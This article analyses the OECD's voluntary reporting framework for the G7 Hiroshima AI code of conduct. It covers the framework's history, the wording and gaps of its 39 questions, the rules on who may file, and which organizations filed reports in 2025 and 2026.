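# The OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI code of conduct and its first company reports

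## Where the framework came from and what it is for

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organizations describe how they manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened it on 7 February 2025 and publishes the answers online. The questions follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023. Version 1 has 39 questions in seven parts, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A report is one organization's published answers, and a filer is the organization that submitted them. In May 2026 the OECD replaced version 1 with a streamlined version 2.0.

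The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. One member holds the presidency each year and steers the work. Japan held it in 2023, followed by Italy (2024), Canada (2025) and France (2026). The group cannot make law and has no permanent staff, so it often hands technical work to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization in Paris that has a secretariat and has long collected comparable information from countries. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, revised in 2024, was the first intergovernmental standard on the subject.

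### The Hiroshima process and its code

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) began with a short passage in the G7 leaders' communiqué from their Hiroshima summit on 20 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group and, by the end of the year, hold discussions on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reprinted the passage in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The passage suggests broad topics (governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation, responsible use) and does not mention a code of conduct.

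In September 2023 the G7 digital ministers agreed that a code for AI developers was urgent and prepared an outline. The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished text on 30 October. On 1 December the ministers endorsed it as part of a policy package that also included an OECD report on generative AI, two sets of guiding principles and joint projects.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the Code for short, consists of 11 actions. In brief, organizations should:

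1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, before and after release;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment;
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
4. share information and report incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management;
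6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users recognize AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where technically feasible;
8. prioritize research on reducing societal, safety and security risks;
9. prioritize AI for global problems such as climate, health and education;
10. advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
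11. manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The Code explains each action in a paragraph or more, with widely varying detail. Under Action 1, it lists seven kinds of risk that developers should attend to, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with the results of their safety evaluations. Much of the rest is worded less firmly. On copyright, for instance, organizations "are encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards". The Code sets no deadlines and no minimum levels of testing or security, so companies with very different practices can each truthfully claim to follow it, and anyone monitoring it has no set standard to judge them against.

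The G7 presented the Code as a stopgap for organizations to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules. In the same text, the governments promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organizations stay accountable. The questionnaire resulted from that promise.

The reports repeatedly use terms from the Code and from the companies' own practice. A developer builds AI models or systems, and a deployer uses them in its own products or work; a large technology company is usually both. Red teaming, which the G7 named as a testing method under Action 1, means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Content provenance, the subject of Action 7, covers methods such as watermarks and signed metadata that show where content came from.

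Two terms that do not appear in the Code, "system card" and "capability threshold", matter for judging how developers carry it out. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Publishing one is a common way to do what Action 3 calls for. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for added safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs tighter security before release if it can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records such thresholds in the first reports from organizations that build highly capable models.

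### From the Trento declaration to the pilot

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024, and the digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. The main text of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) commits them in general terms to carrying the Hiroshima process forward. The commitment relevant to the questionnaire is in an annex, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, where the ministers undertook to introduce tools "for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organizations that commit to it voluntarily. They wanted to foster accountability in the development of advanced AI and to understand the "impact and effectiveness" of the Code.

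Accountability concerns what each organization does. Judging whether the Code is effective is quite different, because it requires knowing what companies were doing before the Code existed and what they would have done without it. A questionnaire about current practice is a weak way to find that out. The mandate also covered only developers that chose to commit to the Code, so the rest fell outside the monitoring.

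The same annex called for outreach beyond the G7. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Japan launched a Friends Group of supporting governments in May 2024, and it had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026. The center is an advocacy group that belongs to the process's partner network. Friends Group members are governments, not companies, and membership does not require anyone to report.

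The G7's digital working group passed the monitoring task to the OECD, and in June the leaders backed the plan at their summit in Apulia. A task force helped to shape the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 names, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Mistral AI. Fourteen of the 17 are companies that build or sell technology. The other three are a German research centre, the French national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The OECD also credits governments, academics and civil society with input, but the developers whose conduct the questionnaire was to monitor had a large role in writing it. They know best what information exists inside a laboratory, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also had an interest in questions that are comfortable to answer.

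Twenty organizations then tested the draft in a pilot. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) says the pilot ran from 9 July to 6 September 2024, but the OECD's own findings give 19 July as the start date. The organizations came from 10 countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency at the time. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, research and academic institutions, and firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services.

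To test the form, pilot participants filled in draft questions based on the 11 actions and told the OECD how well the questions worked. The G7 decided to keep the answers confidential to encourage candor, so outsiders learned nothing from the pilot about how any of the 20 participants managed risk.

What the public did get was a summary of the feedback, the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Participants liked the broad coverage and the close fit with the Code, and several saw in the questionnaire a possible international standard for AI reporting. Their requests for changes were more specific:

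| Requested change | Organizations (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 |
| Allow bullet points, links and other formatting | 13 |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 |
| Explain key terms | 9 |
| Align with other voluntary schemes | 6 |
| Clarify how answers would be used and shared | 6 |

The other schemes participants had in mind were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the White House's voluntary commitments, both earlier sets of pledges by AI companies. Six organizations wanted to know what would happen to their answers, and four of them worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Some participants suggested letting companies choose a disclosure level, such as allowing the OECD to publish their answers only in aggregate.

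Most of these requests would make the form easier to complete. Word limits, examples and defined terms would also have helped readers, because they push organizations towards answering the same question in the same way. Version 1 gave participants little of this, and it came out without length limits. Participants had named "unreasonable risks" as an ambiguous term, but the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* still uses the phrase in its first question, where each organization has to give its own definition. Readers may learn something from seeing 25 definitions, but two companies that both report having no unreasonable risks could mean quite different things.

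The OECD chose to publish the answers and said organizations should leave sensitive material out of them. This settled the participants' worry about confidentiality but made the reports somewhat less informative, since the facts a company is most reluctant to disclose are often the ones that would show whether its safeguards work.

### The launch, and which systems count as advanced

The G7 and the OECD had hoped to finish the framework by the end of 2024. It launched on 7 February 2025, in the week of the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris.

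Pilot participants had also found the term "advanced AI systems" unclear, and the OECD did define this one. According to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the definition covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision, that can affect the real world or a digital one. Its wording is nearly identical to the way governments define an ordinary "AI system" in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The definition is very broad because it does not refer to a model's size, its abilities or the computing power used to build it. It would cover a spam filter that learned from examples or a program that scores loan applications.

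The G7 had written the Code for a much smaller group, the builders of "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products.) The questionnaire about the Code, however, is open to almost anyone who works with AI. The OECD considers this a strength because it let small teams working on regional language models report alongside the largest developers, though it acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare as a result. Another drawback for monitoring is that the number of reports can grow without anyone learning more about the few companies the G7 had in mind in 2023.

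### The stated aims

*G7 reporting framework*, the OECD's front page for the framework, states that the purpose is to encourage "transparency and accountability" among organizations developing advanced AI. The results should make risk-reduction measures transparent and comparable, and help identify and spread good practices.

Some of the aims are harder to reach than others. A report adds to transparency if readers learn something from it that was not already public. Comparability is harder because two organizations must understand a question in the same sense and answer it in similar detail. For good practice to spread, someone at another organization has to read the report and change what they do. Accountability is harder still because, beyond reading the answers, outsiders must be able to tell a good one from a poor one and have some way to act on the difference. None of the stated aims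 includes verification, a check by someone other than the filer that a report is accurate. The second purpose from Trento, finding out whether the Code has any effect, is also missing from the front page.

The OECD has nevertheless described the framework as monitoring from the start. When the OECD (2024) announced the pilot, it spoke of a first step towards "a robust monitoring mechanism". At the launch in February 2025, it said that the initiative "monitors the application" of the Code. When version 2.0 appeared in May 2026, the OECD (2026) was slightly more modest, saying that the framework "contributes to monitoring". In ordinary use, monitoring organizations means watching what they do, whereas the framework collects what they write about themselves.

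## What the 39 questions ask

Version 1 groups its questions by theme into seven parts, and each part's heading lists the relevant actions from the Code without their text. The pilot draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the Code action by action and printed the text of each action above its questions. Each question in version 1 has a number for its part and a letter for its place in that part, so 2g is the seventh question in part 2.

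| Part | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organizational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 2 | 7, 10 |
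| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Every action appears in at least one heading. But the OECD linked actions to whole parts rather than single questions, so a heading can list an action that none of the questions under it mention. Action 10, on technical standards, appears in five headings, but only parts 1, 4 and 5 contain a question that mentions standards (1g, 4h and 5b). A government that wanted to know how filers carry out Action 10 would have to combine answers from those three parts.

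### The parts in turn

Part 1 is about finding risks. Question 1a asks how the filer defines and classifies them. Question 1c asks how the filer tests, for example by red teaming, whether a system is fit to leave the development stage. No question in version 1 comes closer to asking how a company decides to release a model. Question 1f asks whether and how outside experts help assess risks, and whether third parties can report problems to the filer.

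The most demanding question in the form is 2g, on security, which draws on Action 6. It opens by asking how the filer protects its AI systems against digital and physical intrusion, and five sub-items follow:

- how the filer assesses cybersecurity risks and sets policies to deal with them;
- how it protects its most valuable secrets, for example by limiting access to the weights of unreleased models, and how it secures the places where it stores and uses weights and data;
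- how it manages vulnerabilities, and whether it acts on the ones it finds;
- how often it reviews its security measures;
- whether it has a program to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or sabotage.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An outsider would learn a good deal from a full answer to 2g about how hard the weights are to steal. The rest of part 2 covers secure test environments, data quality and bias, copyright, privacy, and the response to problems.

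The last of these, 2h, exists in two versions. In the Word file that the OECD offers for internal drafting, it asks how the filer addresses vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, including after deployment. In the online form, where filers give their official answers, the question ends after "emerging risks". The shorter wording already appears in ExampleCompany (2025), a dummy report with filler text that the OECD put online the day before the launch. Misuse after deployment is a main subject of Action 2. Other questions ask how filers identify misuse (1b) and share information about it (4e), but no question in the online form explicitly asks what they do about it.

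In part 3, question 3a follows Action 3 almost item by item. It asks whether the filer publishes clear documentation of its systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. It then asks how often the filer updates these documents, how they reflect major releases, and which kinds of information they include. It lists the results of safety, security and societal evaluations, red-teaming results, and assessments of effects such as bias and threats to privacy. Question 3d, which was new in version 1, asks about the sources of training data and of the human labelling work behind it.

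Part 4 covers how an organization runs its risk management, including how this fits into its wider governance (4a), whether staff receive training (4b), and whether the organization keeps internal records of how it dealt with incidents (4d). The most important question for outsiders is 4f, which asks whether and how the organization shares information about AI incidents with others, and whether it reports incidents publicly.

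The last three parts are shorter. Part 5 covers how users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system and whether the filer marks AI-generated content. Part 6 covers research on safety, on content provenance and on social and environmental risks. Part 7 is about benefits, with questions on digital literacy, the UN Sustainable Development Goals and work with community groups. All four of its questions end with a request for examples, and no question in the other six parts does.

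### How the questions are worded

The opening words of a question affect how little a filer can write and still have answered it. Sorted that way, the 39 questions divide as follows:

| Opening | Number | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Does your organization", with a yes/no box | 1 | 1d |
| "Does your organization", with free text | 13 | 1g, 3a, 3c, 3d, 3e, 4c, 4f, 4h, 5b, 6c, 7b, 7c, 7d |
| "Is" or "Are", with free text | 4 | 1e, 1f, 4b, 4d |
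| "How" | 14 | 1a, 1h, 2b, 2d, 2e, 2f, 2g, 2h, 3b, 4a, 4e, 4g, 6a, 6b |
| "What" or "When" | 6 | 1b, 2a, 2c, 5a, 6d, 7a |
| "Describe" | 1 | 1c |

Answers to eighteen of the questions can therefore begin with yes or no, although only 1d, which asks whether the filer learns from incident reports, has a box for it. Of the other 17, eleven also ask for an explanation of how, caveats, examples or, in 3a, responses to sub-items. The remaining six (1g, 3c, 3d, 3e, 4h and 6c) ask only for a yes or no. A developer that writes "Yes" under 3d has answered the question as worded, but the reader learns only that it provides some information about its training data somewhere.

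The pilot draft had 25 yes/no boxes, each with space to elaborate, and three lists of options to tick. Free text lets a company explain that it has half of a safeguard, or an unusual version of one, but it makes the answers much harder to count. In the pilot draft, the insider threat program had its own box, so an analyst could have added up the yeses. In version 1, it comes last in 2g, which has eight questions and one space to answer them all. If an answer does not mention insiders, the reader cannot tell whether the company has no program, prefers not to discuss it, or overlooked the question.

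The revision also narrowed some open questions. The OECD had asked pilot participants which metrics they used to evaluate risk quantitatively, while question 1e asks whether the filer uses metrics and with what caveats. Participants also had to list the international AI standards they had adopted, but question 4h asks only whether the filer uses any standards or best practices for risk management.

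Most pilot participants wanted less repetition, and the number of numbered questions fell from 53 to 39. The OECD did this mostly by merging the spaces for answers. Eight of the 39 contain two or more questions on different subjects (1e, 1f, 2f, 2g, 3a, 4a, 4f and 5b). Counting these separately, and ignoring every "if so, how?", gives 56 questions in version 1. The OECD estimates in its instructions that the form takes about three to four hours, depending on what information is at hand. Four hours allows a little over four minutes for each of the 56 questions, including any time spent asking colleagues.

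Question 1e shows what can go wrong. In one paragraph it asks:

1. whether the filer uses metrics to evaluate risks, and with what caveats;
2. whether a diverse set of stakeholders can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it;
3. whether it has incentive programs for people who disclose problems responsibly, such as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

The question's three parts have little to do with one another. A company with a generous bug bounty but no risk metrics can write two good paragraphs about the bounty and appear to have answered the whole question. The OECD requires organizations to answer every question, and its Secretariat checks that they have, but it does not assess the substance, so it would not catch the missing metrics. The omission may be unintentional, since someone working from a colleague's notes can easily miss a part.

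Some questions still overlap despite the merging. The second item in 1e, on whether third parties can report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities, is nearly the same as the end of 1f. Questions 6a and 6c both ask about research on safe and trustworthy AI. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for filers by three Japanese academics, proposes that the OECD combine overlapping items to save work and make answers more consistent.

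For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 filers, in most cases those who had drafted the answers. Many found the intent of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some were unsure whether to describe a particular model or the whole company. The wording of version 1 does not settle this. Question 1c refers to "the model's/system's fitness", while most other questions refer to "your organization", and it does not specify which models a company with ten should write about.

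Several questions also contain an escape clause. Questions 3d and 4f ask about information that the filer shares "as appropriate", 2c asks when testing takes place in secure environments "if at all", and 5a asks about mechanisms "if any". Much of this language comes from the Code. "If any" at least makes clear that the filer can answer no. "As appropriate" is worse for the reader because the filer decides what is appropriate and does not have to explain the decision. For example, a company that thinks it should almost never disclose incidents could truthfully answer yes to 4f.

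### What the form does not ask for

Version 1 does not request any of the seven facts in the next table, though it includes a related question for six of them.

| Fact | Closest question | What the filer has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 3a | Which kinds of results its public documents include |
| Names of the models covered | 1c | How it tests a model or system |
| Numerical thresholds for risk | 1a | How it defines and classifies risks |
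| Officers responsible for decisions | 4a | How AI risk management fits into its governance |
| Failures and incidents that occurred | 4d, 4f | Whether it documents incidents and shares information on them |
| Amounts spent | 6a, 6b, 6d, 7a | What research or investment it pursues, or how |
| Whether a measure is in force or planned | none | |

The online form has fields for the name of the "activity" and the reporting period. In the OECD's dummy report, the activity is called "ExampleService". A filer can enter either a model's name or the title of a company-wide program as the activity.

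Requests for a frequency are almost as rare. Question 2g asks how often the filer reviews its security measures, and 3a asks how often it updates its documentation. Question 4a is similar, asking "when and under what circumstances" the filer updates its policies. No other question calls for an answer that a reader could express as a number. This makes the reports much harder to compare, because one company that "regularly" tests for dangerous abilities may do so every week and another every other year.

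The questions don't separate current measures from planned ones, and this is probably the easiest gap to exploit, even by accident. Most questions are in the present tense, so a careful filer will describe what it does now. But an organization that has just approved a policy may sincerely believe it "has" one. The handbook by Ema and colleagues tells filers to label measures as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented, and to add a brief roadmap. This is good advice, but the handbook came out on 27 November 2025, when 24 of the 25 first-round reports were already online. Bogen and colleagues found that most of those 24 did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or piloted ones.

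Version 1 also omits parts of the Code itself. The pilot draft listed the dangers from Action 1 above its first question, which was about how the organization identified them. Version 1 mentions bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, but not weapons, offensive hacking or models that copy themselves. A developer of a very capable model could therefore answer every question in part 1 without mentioning weapons, and the reader would not know whether the developer had tested for them. The G7 also called for testing at several checkpoints in a system's life and for developers to make datasets and decisions traceable. Version 1 dropped the pilot draft's question about checkpoints, and neither version has a question about traceability. Version 1 also dropped a pilot question on how organizations comply with the law in different countries.

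Version 1 has no question about whether filers follow the Code or which of the 11 actions they do not carry out, so readers have to work that out from the answers.

The OECD had some good reasons to keep the questions general. Because the answers are public, a precise description of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Spending on safety is commercially sensitive and hard to define, since much safety work also improves the product. Test scores from companies that run different tests are not comparable. And a form with strict numerical fields would have suited few of the small firms the OECD wanted to include.

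These reasons apply to only part of the list. A company gives away very little by naming the models its answers cover, the officer who approves a release, or the date a policy took effect. The OECD evidently decided that companies could give more detail, because its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks who has the authority to deploy a model and how the company sets thresholds for severe risks.

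### One question, answered twice

Question 2f has two parts. The first asks how the filer protects privacy, and the second how it keeps its systems from revealing confidential or sensitive information. In the pilot draft these were two questions with separate spaces. Here is an invented answer that satisfies the wording of both:

> We follow our privacy policy, and we filter our systems' outputs for sensitive data.

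This answer is 14 words long, and almost any AI company could truthfully write it. It is still more informative than the one-sentence answer under 2f in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which only refers the reader elsewhere.

Suppose the reader is a hospital that wants to let its doctors use a chatbot. The hospital needs to know whether the developer keeps what the doctors type, for how long, who can read it, and whether it will end up in the training data of the next model. A privacy regulator will care more about the people whose data the developer collected from the web. Models sometimes memorize pieces of their training data and repeat them when a user prompts them in the right way, so the regulator needs to know what the developer removed before training, how often the finished model still leaks personal details, and whether people can have their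 data taken out. An answer that served both readers might look like this (the company and all the figures are invented):

> This answer covers Model A and our chat service as of 1 April 2025. Before training, we run a filter that removes phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers. In a sample we checked by hand, it missed 3% of them. We train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but not on business customers' conversations. When a user deletes a conversation, we erase it within 30 days, and until then only our abuse team can read it. Before release, testers tried 20,000 times to make the model reveal personal data from its training set and succeeded 12 times. We then blocked the methods that worked. Our chief privacy officer approved the release. Last year we received 410 requests to remove personal data and met 380 of them. We also confirmed two leaks of customer data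 and told both customers. We plan to let people search the training set for their own data, but we have not built this yet.

A company's lawyers might want to cut the mention of the two leaks and perhaps of the 12 successful attempts. The remaining 150 or so words would still give the hospital most of what it needs. The longer answer differs from the short one mainly by including facts that version 1 never requests: a named model, a date, test results, a responsible officer, failures, and a distinction between what exists and what the company only plans.

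Bogen and colleagues partly blame thin answers on the many questions of the form "Does your organization do X?", and they use privacy as their example. Companies tended to say that they had privacy policies but said little about what they did to hide personal details in training data or to stop models from repeating what users had typed. The diagnosis fits 3c, which asks whether the filer discloses its privacy policies, but not 2f, which opens with "How" twice. A filer can still satisfy 2f with one vague sentence because it does not specify which data, safeguards or tests to describe. Action 11 of the Code is more specific. It mentions privacy-preserving training techniques, and also testing and fine-tuning so that systems do not divulge confidential data. If the OECD had included both in 2f, a filer that used neither would have had to say so or visibly avoid the point.

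## How reports are filed and who has filed them

Before an organization can file answers to these questions, it has to be based in the right country. For version 1, the OECD accepted organizations from any jurisdiction that met at least one of three conditions:

- it is a member of the OECD;
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that has since joined forces with the OECD's own work on AI;
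- it has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which countries outside the OECD can also do.

Eligibility to file depends on where an organization is located, regardless of what it builds. The Indian IT company Infosys could file because India, though not an OECD member, belongs to GPAI. A preparatory school in South Korea could also file. An AI laboratory in the United Arab Emirates could not, although the country's government belongs to the Friends Group.

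Bogen and colleagues identified 13 Friends Group countries whose organizations the rule excluded: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They were unsure about Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the European Union's own adherence to the Recommendation might cover organizations there. Of the ten clear cases, Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD, which would make their organizations eligible. The list may be longer now, because it dates from when the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region.

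Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to admit organizations from every Friends Group country. The current restriction to countries that adhere to the Recommendation seems to achieve little. The filer's government has no part in the procedure, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so a report from Indonesia would be no more trouble to handle than one from Japan. The rule may give governments a small extra reason to adhere, but a company in Nigeria that wants to file cannot make its government do so.

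Version 2.0 probably kept the rule. The OECD's FAQ, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, still says that organizations must be based in an eligible jurisdiction and that the Secretariat will check this. The OECD's general description of version 2.0 says that the framework is open to organizations "across the AI value chain" and does not mention countries. That phrase refers to kinds of organization, such as developers and deployers, so it doesn't show whether the rule still applies. None of the reports the OECD had published by the end of November 2026 came from the 13 countries.

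### From draft to publication

An eligible organization fills in the form on the OECD's website, where it can save a draft. When it submits, it attests that everything in the report is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at that time. This promise is fairly weak. An honest mistake does not break it, and a filer that drops a policy a month later does not have to correct the published answer before its next report. The promise also covers only what the filer wrote, so a company that leaves out its worst incident can still attest in good faith.

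The Secretariat then checks that the organization is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD may also ask for supporting information that it will not publish, or for an extra submission between yearly reports. The rules do not specify what would prompt such a request.

The OECD then publishes the report under the filer's name without removing anything. The current OECD disclaimer makes the filer responsible for whatever it discloses, even by accident. Filers also have to confirm that they have all necessary internal approvals. An organization that completes the form and commits to the Code gets its name and logo on a public list called the HAIP Brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

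The first filing deadline was 15 April 2025, and organizations have since been able to file at any time. The OECD has been less clear about whether filers must renew their reports. Its rules require them to complete the form at least every 12 months, but in its launch announcement the OECD said they were "welcome" to update their reports annually, and it "invited" them to do so when version 2.0 came out.

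In practice, companies have timed their reports more by the invitation than by the 12-month rule. Sixteen of the 2025 filers reported again in 2026, but only Hitachi and Infosys, which had first filed late in 2025, did so within 12 months. The other 14 had filed by 23 April 2025, and the second round of reports only began arriving in June 2026, partly because the OECD did not open version 2.0 until 28 May.

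### The 25 filers of 2025

The dates in the next table come from the OECD's online register of reports. Bogen and colleagues assigned the size classes using the OECD's scale, where a micro enterprise has fewer than 10 employees, a medium one 50 to 249 and a large one 250 or more. Infosys filed too late for their list, but it counts as large because it employs hundreds of thousands of people. The last column shows the status on 30 November 2026.

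| Organization | Country | Size | Published in 2025 | Filed again in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGOIT | Romania | Micro | 15 February | Yes |
| West Lake (Palo Alto Research) | United States | Micro | 17 March | No |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Large | 20 March | No |
| Data Privacy and AI | Germany | Micro | 5 April | Yes |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | Medium | 5 April | Yes |
| NTT | Japan | Large | 11 April | Yes |
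| Preferred Networks | Japan | Large | 11 April | No |
| TELUS | Canada | Large | 11 April | Yes |
| KYP.ai | Germany | Medium | 14 April | No |
| Anthropic | United States | Large | 15 April | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Large | 15 April | Yes |
| NEC | Japan | Large | 15 April | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Large | 15 April | Yes |
| Salesforce | United States | Large | 15 April | Yes |
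| SoftBank | Japan | Large | 16 April | No |
| Google | United States | Large | 18 April | Yes |
| KDDI | Japan | Large | 18 April | Yes |
| Fujitsu | Japan | Large | 22 April | Yes |
| Rakuten | Japan | Large | 23 April | Yes |
| TELUS Digital | Canada | Large | 28 May | No |
| Milestone | Denmark | Large | 15 October | No |
| Amazon | United States | Large | 31 October | No |
| Hitachi | Japan | Large | 13 November | Yes |
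| ABEJA | Japan | Medium | 18 November | No |
| Infosys | India | Large | 29 December | Yes |

Nine of the 25 filers are from Japan and seven are from the United States. Nineteen are large, and none falls in the OECD's "small" class of 10 to 49 employees, where one would expect many AI start-ups. Only a minority build the most advanced models, although the G7 wrote the Code for companies that do. The table has about as many telephone companies (NTT, KDDI, SoftBank and TELUS) as leading AI laboratories. Some filers are even less connected to advanced AI. Data Privacy and AI, a consulting firm, used its report to outline how it advises clients, and TELUS Digital marked several parts of the form as not applicable because, as Bogen and colleagues note, it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

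Sources give different totals for 2025, mostly because they counted at different times. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 organizations, which matches the register up to 23 April. The list under that announcement has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also gives 19 and calls them all companies, including the Korean school. The Center for AI and Digital Policy dates the first wave to 22 April and counts 17, the number of reports in the register from before that day.

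The number 20 comes from the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which analyzes the version 1 reports. Going by the dates, TELUS Digital was the twentieth organization to file. An OECD blog post about the analysis dates all 20 reports to April 2025, but TELUS Digital's came about a month later. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA had filed by late November, so Bogen and colleagues worked with 24 reports. Infosys filed the 25th just before the end of the year.

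The OECD now says on its page for version 2.0 that the analysis covered all 25 reports. This cannot be right, because the analysis came out in September 2025, before five of them existed. The OECD's findings therefore leave out those five reports, which include Amazon's.

All 13 companies that pledged at the launch to complete the form did so. Twelve of their reports appeared in April 2025, seven by the deadline and five within eight days after it. Amazon's appeared on 31 October, more than six months late. Another 12 organizations filed in 2025 without having pledged at the launch.

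### The second round

According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organizations submitted 31 reports on version 2.0 between June and September 2026. All 31 were published on 2 October, according to the register, so those submitted in June took at least three months to become public. Four more appeared in November, bringing the total to 35 reports for 2026 and 60 reports from 44 organizations over the two years.

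Sixteen of the 35 reports come from organizations that had also filed in 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The nine 2025 filers that had not filed again by 30 November are Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, AI21 Labs, ABEJA, KYP.ai, Milestone, TELUS Digital and West Lake. By then, more than 12 months had passed since each of them filed. TELUS Digital's parent company did report again, however.

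The other 19 reports are from newcomers. Ten of these are French: Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP and Zaion. No French organization filed in 2025. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, during France's G7 presidency, with small and medium-sized enterprises particularly in mind. Several of the ten look like small or medium-sized firms, though the register does not record size. RATP is an exception, since it runs most of the Paris metro and employs tens of thousands of people.

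Outside France, the number of filers grew modestly. Canada added three, Japan and the United States two each, and South Korea and Luxembourg one each. Two G7 members, Italy and the United Kingdom, had no filers in either round, although Google DeepMind, Google's British AI laboratory, helped design the questionnaire.

Many of the newcomers use AI in a service, such as legal research (Jus Mundi) or matching freelancers with clients (Malt). Their reports are still relevant to current risks. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the first 31 filers of 2026 build or deploy AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps with limited human direction. But Canada's Cohere is the only newcomer well known for building large language models. Amazon, AI21 Labs and Preferred Networks, which all build such models, had dropped out for the time being. The second round therefore had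 ten more reports than the first but covered slightly fewer of the known model developers.

Pledges were a much poorer guide to who would file in 2026 than in 2025. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it published a list of about 55 organizations that had promised to report. Six months later, only about 20 of them had. Those that had not included Mistral AI, Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando, as well as five organizations that had filed in 2025 (Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and KYP.ai). Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi filed without being on the list.

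The comparison is a little unfair to the second group, because the 13 companies of 2025 were nearly all large and had a deadline. In 2026 the OECD asked for reports by 1 September only from organizations that wanted to be in its next review, and in November it said that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 would inform a forthcoming analysis. Some of the missing organizations may well file by then. Until they do, the OECD's figure of more than 50 pledges is a better measure of interest in the framework than of participation.

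### The developers that have not filed

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not file in either round. All three develop large models and were eligible because they are based in OECD countries (Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France). Meta and Mistral also sat on the questionnaire's task force. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had filed in the first round. Databricks, an American data and AI company, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also took part in the task force and have never filed.

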